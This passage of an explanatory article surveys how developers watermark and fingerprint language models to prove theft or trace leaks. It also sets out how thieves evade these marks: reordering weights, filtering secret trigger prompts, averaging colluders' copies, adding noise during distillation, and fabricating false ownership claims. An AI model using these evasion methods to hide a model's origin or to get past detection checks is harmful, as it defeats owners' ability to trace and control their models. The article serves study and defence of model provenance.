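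The owner makes a list of 256 random orders for each place in the network where the weights can be reordered. Each byte of the recipient's identifier selects the order used at one place. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has two such places in each of its 32 layers, so it can hold a 64-byte identifier. Marking a copy took 3.5 seconds, or 37 seconds for a model with 70 billion parameters. To read a byte, the owner applies all 256 orders to the original weights at that place and finds which result is closest to the suspect's weights.

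Fernandez and colleagues admit that a recipient who knows the method can reorder the neurons again without making the model worse. The owner could still recognise the copy as theirs but would not know who leaked it.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, instead tie the mark to something that reordering does not change. A transformer's attention layers multiply two rows of numbers, called a query and a key, and their product stays the same if someone shuffles or rescales the weights without altering the model's behaviour. The owner calculates a set of numbers from these products for some tokens. For 50 other tokens, the owner uses a secret key to shuffle the row of weights that represents the token, then changes a few entries so that the row and the calculated numbers multiply to zero.

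In simplified form, if the calculated numbers are (2, 1, −1) and the shuffled row is (1, $u$, 5), the owner needs

$$2\cdot 1 + u - 5 = 0$$

and therefore sets $u$ to 3. To test a suspect model, the owner repeats the multiplication with the secret key and with many random shuffles. In a marked model, the secret key's result should be among the closest to zero at most of the 50 positions.

Before checking for the mark, the owner must put the suspect model's weights back in their original order by comparing their directions with those of the unmarked model's weights, much as ArrowMatch does to undo obfuscation. The mark hardly affected quality. Llama3-8B averaged 65.6% on ten tests both before and after single-user marking.

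*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores each bit of the watermark in a fact the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The owner generates two random perpendicular directions, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner then edits the weights slightly to turn the model's hidden state for "Paris" towards the direction for the chosen bit, while keeping "France" as the answer. With 64 facts, the mark has 64 bits. To read them, the owner runs the facts through the suspect model and checks which direction each hidden state is closer to.

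The idea is that a thief who wants to keep the model's knowledge will also preserve the mark. But SEAL may harm performance more than Dai and colleagues suggest. They call the effect negligible, with average changes across 15 tests of 0.022 for a 64-bit mark and 0.058 for a 512-bit mark. The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, so these are changes of 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points, and a developer competing on benchmark results probably wouldn't accept either.

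### Secret prompts

Trigger watermarks are secret prompts that a model has learned to answer oddly. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to three groups in 2018, including Adi and colleagues. These groups adapted it from backdoor attacks, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave when it receives a particular input.

Instructional fingerprinting, a 2024 method, marks a language model by fine-tuning it on secret instructions, each paired with a fixed reply. Its prompts are easy to spot. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) reports that their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, averaged 1,048, compared with 48 for a set of ordinary instructions. A thief could therefore configure the server to reject prompts with very high perplexity.

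In Chain & Hash, a method from Russinovich and colleagues, the owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". The owner then hashes each question together with both full lists, and the hash determines which answer the model learns to give. This prevents someone from looking at a model's existing answers and then claiming to have chosen them. The method can use ordinary-looking questions, which had a perplexity of 86.

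If the owner has to reveal questions to prove a claim, other thieves can then block them, so ten questions soon run out. Nasery and colleagues therefore looked for a way to add thousands. Teaching a model random answers to ordinary questions damages it, so they choose answers that are unlikely but sensible. For example, a model might complete "The best season to visit Kyoto is" with "spring" 55% of the time and "autumn" 30%, followed by "winter", "summer" and "January". The owner excludes the most likely words that together cover at least 80% of the probability, here "spring" and "autumn", and picks at random from the next three.

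Llama-3.1-8B can hold 24,576 of these triggers without a significant loss of performance. With 1,024 triggers, the model scored 61.1 on a set of standard tests, compared with 55.8 when the triggers were paired with random answers.

EverTracer does without odd answers altogether. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. A model usually gives a memorised text a noticeably higher probability than slightly reworded versions, so the owner calculates

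$$D(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(x')$$

where $x$ is the text and each $x'$ is a version with 30% of its tokens replaced. Some texts are simply more natural than their rewordings. To correct for this, the owner subtracts the same quantity for a reference model trained on similar texts but not on these.

Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that at most 5% of unfamiliar texts passed, while 97% to 100% of memorised texts passed. If an unrelated model had an independent 5% chance of passing on each text, it would pass on 20 or more out of 100 about once in ten million tries. But the texts came from two public news collections, and another developer's model could have memorised the same articles if it was trained on them, so an owner should use private texts.

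### Traits that nobody inserted

Owners who did not mark their model before it was stolen can still compare its weights with those of the suspected copy. The cosine comparison that ArrowMatch uses works for this too, because fine-tuning hardly changes the directions of the weights. HuRef, one of the better-known methods, also relies on these directions staying stable. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares a cruder measure, the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, layer by layer.

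REEF, another method, compares the models' internal representations. The owner runs the same $n$ prompts through both models and records the hidden states in tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt. After subtracting each column's average, the owner calculates $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, which record how similar each model finds every pair of prompts. The score is the cosine between these two tables:

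$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Shuffling the neurons does not change $K$ or $L$, so it cannot hide the relationship. The comparison also works when the two models' hidden states differ in length.

In January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had built its model for a South Korean national project that required developers to train their models from scratch. Ko's evidence, KoreaTechDesk reports, came from a comparison of the two models' weights, which showed a cosine similarity of 96.8% between their LayerNorm parameters. These parameters rescale the numbers passing between layers.

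Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity "a statistical illusion". This is plausible because LayerNorm scales usually start at 1 and are mostly positive, and two lists of positive numbers of similar size have a high cosine similarity even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.96. Subtracting each list's average first changes the cosine to −0.86, because the second list tends to be low where the first is high.

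*solar vs glm*, an analysis from Sionic AI's GitHub account, concludes that LayerNorm alone is not enough to determine whether one model derives from another. It reports a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and a model derived from it, and about 0.02 for an independent model.

The day after the accusation, Kim showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the dispute ended there. Ko could have avoided the mistake by first measuring the similarity between several models known to be unrelated.

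### What the owner can see of the suspect

Many of these tests are useless if the thief offers the model only through an API.

| Mark | What the owner needs from the suspect model | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues' watermark | Weights | The secret table |
| Fernandez and colleagues' reordering; Guo and colleagues' watermark | Weights | The original weights and the secret keys |
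| SEAL | Weights, or logits for chosen tokens | The secret facts and directions |
| Chain & Hash; Nasery and colleagues' triggers | Text answers | The secret prompts |
| EverTracer | The probability of a text the owner supplies | The secret texts and a reference model |
| HuRef, REEF | Weights or hidden states | The original model |

An owner may get the stolen weights if someone posts them online or a court orders their disclosure. Otherwise, only the trigger methods that need nothing more than plain-text output are likely to work. APIs often return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the last-layer extraction attack. Dai and colleagues do consider it realistic to get logits for chosen tokens, because many APIs return them, but a thief running a private service has even less reason than a public provider to do so. If the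 thief uses the model only in-house, the owner cannot test it.

Owners can also use software to try to recognise an unmarked model from its answers. In tests by Dai and colleagues, most such methods did little better than chance at telling whether one model was derived from another, while HuRef and REEF were almost always right.

A model's style also depends on the conversation so far. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied services that start a conversation with the model a customer paid for and then switch to a cheaper one, which imitates the earlier replies. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, the detection rate fell from 97% to 72%. Tests that send special prompts raised false alarms in long conversations, in some cases flagging the genuine model every time. Asking the genuine model to continue the same conversation and comparing the replies reduced false alarms to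 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four turns. An owner could use the same approach on a suspected thief's API, although a fine-tuned copy might be harder to recognise.

### How often an unrelated model matches

If each bit read from an unrelated model is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a 32-bit mark matches by chance with probability $2^{-32}$, or about 2.3 in ten billion. Across a million unrelated models, the chance of at least one match is

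$$1 - (1 - 2^{-32})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.02\%$$

A stolen copy may have a few wrong bits after the thief has altered it, so the owner may want to accept an imperfect match. With up to $e$ wrong bits allowed, the probability for one model becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{i=0}^{e}\binom{32}{i}$$

because there are $\binom{32}{i}$ ways to get exactly $i$ bits wrong.

| Wrong bits allowed | Patterns that count as a match | Chance for one unrelated model | Chance of any match among a million |
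|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 in ten billion | 0.02% |
| 1 | 33 | 7.7 in a billion | 0.8% |
| 2 | 529 | 1.2 in ten million | 12% |
| 3 | 5,489 | 1.3 in a million | 72% |
| 4 | 41,449 | 9.7 in a million | Over 99.9% |

A longer mark tolerates many more errors. With 64 bits, the owner can allow eight wrong ones and have about the same false-match rate as with a perfect 32-bit match. Dai and colleagues recommend accepting only a perfect match on all 64 bits, which seems too strict. When they read the mark through logits in one test, three of the five models had one wrong bit, so their rule would have rejected them. Allowing one error would raise the chance of a false match only to about 3.5 in a billion billion.

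Guo and colleagues' figures show the same trade-off. After fine-tuning, they accept a match if at least 30 of the 50 positions rank in the top 20%. An owner with 100,000 users would accuse the wrong user 0.007% of the time. For a model that kept its mark less well, they lowered the requirement to 28 positions, which raised the false-accusation rate to 0.2%.

Trigger watermarks often have a higher false-match rate. Russinovich and colleagues require only two correct answers out of ten to declare a match. Based on their measurements, they assume that an unrelated model answers any one question correctly once in a thousand tries, and calculate a false-match rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. That is low enough for testing one suspect model, but a search through a million models would produce about 45 false matches. Requiring three correct answers would reduce the chance of any false match in that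 search to about 11%.

Nasery and colleagues can limit false matches without knowing anything about the other model. They choose each answer at random from three candidates, so a model that has never seen the triggers has at most a one-in-three chance of giving the right one. For $M$ triggers and a threshold of $m$ matches, the false-match rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{3}\right)^2\right)$$

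With 100 triggers and a threshold of 60, this is about seven in ten million.

The calculations for a million models assume that the models are independent, but many models on a hosting site descend from the same few base models and share most of their weights. If a popular base model matched by chance, many of its descendants probably would too.

### Tracing a leak to one recipient

A developer that sends its model to several customers can put a different mark in each copy. If a copy turns up online, the developer can read the mark to identify which customer received it. In 2024, after a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model, Mistral's chief executive said the model was watermarked.

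Checking a suspect model against many marks makes a false match more likely. For an owner checking a million models, going from one 32-bit mark to 1,000 different ones raises the chance of at least one false match from 0.02% to about 21%. The marks therefore have to be longer. Fernandez and colleagues' 64 bytes are more than enough, since an unrelated model would match at least half of the bytes with a probability of roughly $10^{-59}$.

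Marks are harder to protect when recipients compare their copies. Any weights that differ must be part of a mark, so the recipients can change or average them. But they can't see the parts of the mark that all their copies share. Suppose Ana's mark is 1100, Ben's is 1010 and Carla's is 0110. Ana and Ben find that their copies differ in the second and third bits and scramble both. The first bit is still 1, which clears Carla because hers is 0.

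Designers of fingerprinting codes choose marks so that this kind of reasoning works for large groups. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) illustrates them with a film distributor that sends advance copies to reviewers. For one such code, the length of the mark grows in proportion to

$$(c\log c)^2 \log n$$

for $n$ recipients and $c$ colluders. Going from a thousand recipients to a million only doubles the length, but going from two colluders to ten multiplies it by almost 280. The formula also leaves out very large constant factors. SEAL's longest mark has 1,024 bits, which is probably too short to identify anyone in a large group.

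Guo and colleagues try to make the marks harder to find by adding random noise to the unmarked weights, so that copies differ in many other places. In their tests, colluders averaged up to eight copies. The owner could detect all eight with the best settings for Llama3-8B, but fewer with other settings.

Colluders can evade trigger watermarks by running several copies at once and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each trigger into a random selection of copies, so that some triggers are in all the colluders' copies and produce the same odd answer from each. The owner gives every recipient a point for each successful trigger that was put in their copy, and accuses the recipient with the most points.

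In a simulation with 2,048 recipients and three colluders, each copy contained about 24% of the triggers. With 2,048 triggers, about 29 would be in all three colluders' copies, and an innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of those. With more than 2,048 triggers, the owner identified a colluder almost every time.

The number of triggers needed rises steeply with the number of colluders. Nasery and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in practice, because a group that runs five copies to answer each question pays five times as much for computing. Colluders could avoid that cost by averaging their copies into a single model, as Guo and colleagues did in their tests.

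## Whether marks survive alteration and hold up as proof

A thief who suspects that a stolen model carries a mark can alter the weights before using them. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which proposes a new trigger watermark, lists fine-tuning, pruning (removing the weights that seem to matter least) and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) as ways to do this. The thief also controls the server, as *iSeal* (2025) points out, and can refuse suspicious questions or change the answers. But a thief who wants to use the model has to avoid damaging it much.

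Most figures on how well marks survive come from the marks' designers, who usually test ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. Attackers who know how a mark works are much better at removing it.

### Changes to the weights

Fine-tuning weakens trigger watermarks because a model learns its odd answers from a small number of examples, and nothing in the new training data reinforces them. Xu and colleagues compared EverTracer, their own method, with three others on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One of these, ProFlingo, leaves the model unchanged and searches for near-gibberish text that makes it answer a simple question wrongly. The table shows the percentage of secret prompts or texts that still identified the model.

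| Method | Unaltered model | Fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions | Fine-tuned on 15,000 instructions | Careful pruning | Cruder pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain & Hash | 90 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30–40 |
| ProFlingo | 100 | 100 | 74 | 2 | 4–24 |
| EverTracer | 98 | 79 | 78 | 72 | 13–27 |

ProFlingo's prompts probably depend on fine details of the weights, which light fine-tuning mostly preserves and pruning destroys. EverTracer checks for memorised texts, which fine-tuning on other material doesn't quickly erase. Even its lowest figure, 13%, would justify a closer look, though not an accusation. At a threshold that 5% of unfamiliar texts pass, 13 or more out of 100 independent texts would pass by chance about once in 700 tests.

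The results vary a lot between models. After the larger round of fine-tuning, EverTracer's rate fell to 18% on Mistral-7B, while instructional fingerprinting stayed at 100% on the same model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results for instructional fingerprinting differ from those its designers reported.

Marks in the weights should survive fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning hardly changes the directions of the weights. Dai and colleagues tested SEAL, which hides each bit in a fact the model knows. When they read the mark from the weights, at most 0.95% of the bits were wrong after fine-tuning, 8-bit quantisation or merging with another model. Reading it through logits was less reliable, with up to 4.1% of a 256-bit mark, or about ten bits, wrong after merging. Their rule accepts only a perfect match, so it would not have identified such a model as stolen.

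These tests were fairly gentle. By default, the simulated thief changed only six of the model's layers. Rounding to 8 bits changes each weight very little, and a thief who wants a small file might round to 4 bits or fewer. To test merging, Dai and colleagues averaged the marked model's weights with those of a fine-tuned copy of it, with the marked model contributing 70% of the average.

Xu and colleagues merged a marked Mistral model with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, which had no mark. The Chain & Hash mark had already weakened badly when the marked model made up 70% of the mixture, while the EverTracer mark still worked at 10%.

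A thief can change a model's weights without changing its answers by reordering the neurons in a layer or, in networks that use ReLU, by doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out. Trigger watermarks survive because they depend only on the model's answers, but a pattern that depends on the position of each weight can disappear. In the previous section's example, the marked weights (0.35, −0.25, 0.25) gave the sums 1.1 and 0.15, which the owner reads as two 1s. If the thief swaps the first two weights, the sums become −0.1 and 1.35, and the owner reads the first bit as 0.

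An owner who kept the original weights can often undo any reordering before reading the mark, as Guo and colleagues do. Dai and colleagues' five kinds of attack include neither reordering nor rescaling.

### Control over the questions and answers

A thief who rents out a stolen model can defeat a trigger watermark by hiding it from the owner, without removing it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes that an owner can test through an API. Three of the researchers had helped design one of the ten. The attacker in the study has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts.

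Most of the schemes train the model to give fixed answers, and a model assigns unusually high probability to an answer it has memorised. The server can detect this and steer the model towards a different answer. Designers can't simply lower the probability, because fine-tuning then removes the memorised answers more easily.

Other schemes use prompts that look nothing like normal text. Xu and colleagues found that ProFlingo's prompts had an average perplexity of over 11,000, compared with 48 for ordinary instructions, so a filter can reject them without blocking genuine customers' requests.

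The table shows, for nine of the ten schemes, the share of secret queries that failed to identify the model, even when the owner accepted the right answer anywhere in the reply. Loss of quality is the relative drop in the model's average score on four standard tests.

| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Queries evaded | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | A fixed odd reply | 100% | Under 5% |
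| Chain & Hash | A word chosen by hashing | 95% | Under 6% |
| Nasery and colleagues' earlier triggers | An unlikely but sensible word | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | A longer, natural-looking reply | 100% | 5–10% |
| FPEdit | A short phrase paired with another | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Facts about invented novels | 70–95% | Very little |
| ProFlingo, RoFL, MergePrint | Replies to near-gibberish | About 100% | Little or none |

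The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that the attacks bypass all ten schemes "completely". The evasion rates are per query, and an owner can send many queries. Nasery and colleagues put 128 triggers into the model they used to test Chain & Hash, so 95% evasion would leave about six correct answers. An unrelated model would be extremely unlikely to match six by chance, although accepting the word anywhere in the reply makes this somewhat more likely. With the original ten questions and the same evasion rate, the owner would get an average of 0.5 correct answers, fewer than the two the rule requires.

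These experiments used chat models with roughly 1 or 8 billion parameters and did not include models that reason at length before answering. They also rest on the assumption that the thief has no other model good enough to rewrite the answers. This is reasonable, since a thief with such a model would have less reason to steal.

The scheme that held up best puts a statistical mark in the text. While the model writes, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a different division after each token, and the software slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Readers are unlikely to notice, but someone with the key can count. If half the vocabulary is green, then $g$ green tokens in a text of $T$ tokens give the score

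$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

An ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. A text with 130 has a score of 4.2, and a score that high occurs by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes how to train this preference into the weights, so that the model favours green tokens whenever a question concerns a chosen subject, such as health. In the paper's own tests on three models, the mark was always detectable, even after fine-tuning or when the simulated thief paraphrased the answers. Two trigger schemes in the same tests had detection rates between 0% and 40% after fine-tuning.

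Nasery and colleagues were still able to hide this mark in 65% of queries while keeping 92% of the model's quality. The preference also showed up in text on other subjects. About 35% of the texts they generated from unrelated openings carried the mark, which was enough to estimate which tokens were green. But the owner would still detect the mark in 35 answers out of 100, and only one unmarked answer in 100 should pass the test, so the answers together are overwhelming evidence. A thief who noticed somebody asking a lot of questions about health might refuse to answer them.

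### Marks and distillation

A surrogate trained on a model's answers doesn't copy its weights, so a watermark in the weights is lost. Trigger watermarks are usually lost too, because someone who trains a surrogate without knowing the secret prompts never collects the odd answers to them.

A statistical mark is more likely to carry over to a surrogate because the provider adds it to every answer as the model writes. A surrogate that learns to imitate those answers also learns to prefer green tokens in the same places, and the provider can look for this preference in the surrogate's text. The strength of the preference depends on how much marked text the surrogate was trained on.

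The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested three methods of this general kind. The researchers used several extraction attacks to train surrogates on 1,000 marked answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran each method's detector on the surrogates. ADFP often produced no signal. GINSEW worked best against the attack that generates its own follow-up questions. With Radioactivity, a surrogate trained on marked answers sometimes looked less suspicious than one trained on clean answers.

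They also tried rewriting the marked answers before training. In the simplest attack, where Radioactivity had left a detectable signal, both ways of rewriting weakened that signal, but the surrogate model also got worse.

| Text used for training | Surrogate's average accuracy | Similarity to the victim's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answers | 58.3% | 0.374 |
| Marked answers | 58.1% | 0.377 |
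| Marked answers, paraphrased | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Marked answers, translated into French and back | 48.6% | 0.088 |

A distiller who cares only about test scores could accept the two points lost by paraphrasing.

In *δ-Steal*, Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) add random noise during training to the vectors that represent words, without changing the words. The noise blurs the mark's fine statistical pattern more than the meaning. They fine-tuned surrogate models on 10,000 marked texts. For a green-token mark, the highest share of surrogate outputs that escaped the provider's detector was 96.95%, with Mistral-7B.

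This can greatly reduce the surrogate's accuracy. At noise levels below the one that produced that best result, Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 58.6% to between 39% and 42%. With another type of mark, it fell as low as 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 lost only 0.4 to 2.6 points at the same noise levels, but fewer of its outputs escaped detection.

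As with the trigger schemes, the provider can test more than one output. Dang and colleagues used 2,000 test prompts, so even if 96.95% of the outputs escaped detection, the detector would flag about 61. If it flags one unmarked text in 100, the provider would expect only 20 flags from 2,000 unmarked texts.

More training data also makes the mark harder to hide. With Llama 2 and a fixed amount of noise, the share of outputs that escaped fell steadily:

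| Marked texts used for training | Outputs that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 45% |

The high figures at the top are probably due as much to the small amount of training as to the noise, because a surrogate trained on 100 texts has learned little of anything, including the mark. The campaign Anthropic described involved over 16 million exchanges. If the trend continues at that scale, a mark could be easier to find in a real surrogate than these experiments suggest, but only if the provider was marking its answers at the time.

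In July 2026 Lv, Zhou and colleagues presented ReasMark, a watermark for a model's reasoning designed to survive distillation. Reasoning is a sensible place for a mark because it is among the most valuable things a distiller can copy and because careless rewriting could easily spoil it. The October benchmark did not include ReasMark, so it does not independently test how long the mark lasts.

### Fabricated matches

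An accuser can cheat too. With a weight watermark like that of Uchida and colleagues, anyone who can download a model can work backwards from its weights to a "secret" table that turns them into whatever message they like.

The usual remedy is to register the secret in advance. The owner computes a hash of the model, the secret and their own name, and publishes it with a trusted timestamp. The hash reveals nothing useful, but the owner can't later change what went into it. A table invented after the suspect model came out would be timestamped too late.

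Registration matters for Chain & Hash as well. An accuser who has seen a model's answers could keep varying the list of questions and recomputing the hashes. At a false-match rate of about 4.5 in 100,000, they would expect a match after about 22,000 attempts, which a computer could run very quickly. Requiring the accuser to register before the suspect model exists prevents this, because there are no answers to check against yet.

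*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an attack on image classifiers that even a timestamp does not stop. It uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An image that fools one classifier often fools others trained on similar data. A dishonest developer can therefore prepare 100 such images and register them as secret triggers years before the victim's model exists. When a competitor releases an independent model, that model makes the same mistakes and appears to be a copy.

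Liu and colleagues tried this on six published schemes. In the one designed by Adi and colleagues, a judge who set the threshold halfway between independent and stolen models would accept a match on 29% of the triggers, and independent models matched on at least 94%. The accuser's own model could be clearly less accurate than the one being claimed, at 75% against 86%. They also made a false ownership claim succeed against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image service, which matched on 68% of the triggers when the threshold was 42%. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, excluding the time to train a few helper models.

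The competitor can train its model to resist adversarial examples, but this reduced the match only to 32.5%, still above that scheme's threshold. It also lowered accuracy by three points and made training take 3 to 30 times longer. A better defence is for the judge to run the triggers on several models known to be independent. If those appear stolen too, the triggers don't prove theft. The judge could also choose the triggers, which prevents the accuser from preparing them but requires involving the judge before the owner marks each model.

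*FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same kind of false claim and proposes a technical remedy. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), FIT-Print requires the fingerprint to produce a signature specific to one model, so a dishonest accuser can't rely on behaviour that many models share.

It is unclear how easily someone could fabricate a match against a language model. It should be harder than in the face-recognition test, which had only two possible answers per question, because a language model can reply with almost anything. But a judge who accepts a few matching words out of a short list gives up much of that advantage.

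### What a court would need

A court-appointed expert who wanted to rely on a mark should be able to check the following:

- The owner registered the secret, the test and the threshold before the suspect model came out.
- Unrelated models fail the test, including models from the same family as the suspect.
- The suspect handed over its weights, or at least could not change its server's behaviour during the test.

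The third condition is the hardest for a private company to arrange, because a suspect who expects the test can filter the model's answers. A court or regulator that can demand the weights could use the white-box methods, which are the most reliable and don't depend on the suspect's server.

Intrinsic fingerprints show that two models are related but not which came first, and *iSeal* warns that anyone with access to a model's API can extract its features and claim them. Dated checkpoints or training records would help show which model came first. Proof-of-learning turns such records into formal evidence by having a judge repeat parts of the training. Liu and colleagues point out that it fails if the thief has changed the model even slightly, and that other researchers have forged the records for less than the cost of training.

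A match also doesn't show how the suspect obtained the model. The suspect may have stolen it, bought it from a thief, or downloaded it legally and broken the licence. The owner would need other evidence, such as access logs, to prove theft.

Publicity decided the best-known disputes. In 2024 a Stanford project team released Llama3-V, which was derived from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without crediting it. Nasery and colleagues report that outsiders tested both models' answers and that the resulting scrutiny led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. The Stanford team apologised. When Mistral's model leaked, the company's chief executive confirmed it, so the watermark was never tested against a denial. In the Upstage dispute, a similarity score helped prompt a false accusation that training logs later helped to end.

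All three models were public, so anyone could examine them, but outsiders can't examine a stolen model that an intelligence service or a hobbyist runs in private. A stolen model that a company sells openly is much easier to test. If the company operates in a country whose courts won't act, though, the owner may be able to do little more than ask customers, cloud providers and hosting sites elsewhere to stop dealing with it.
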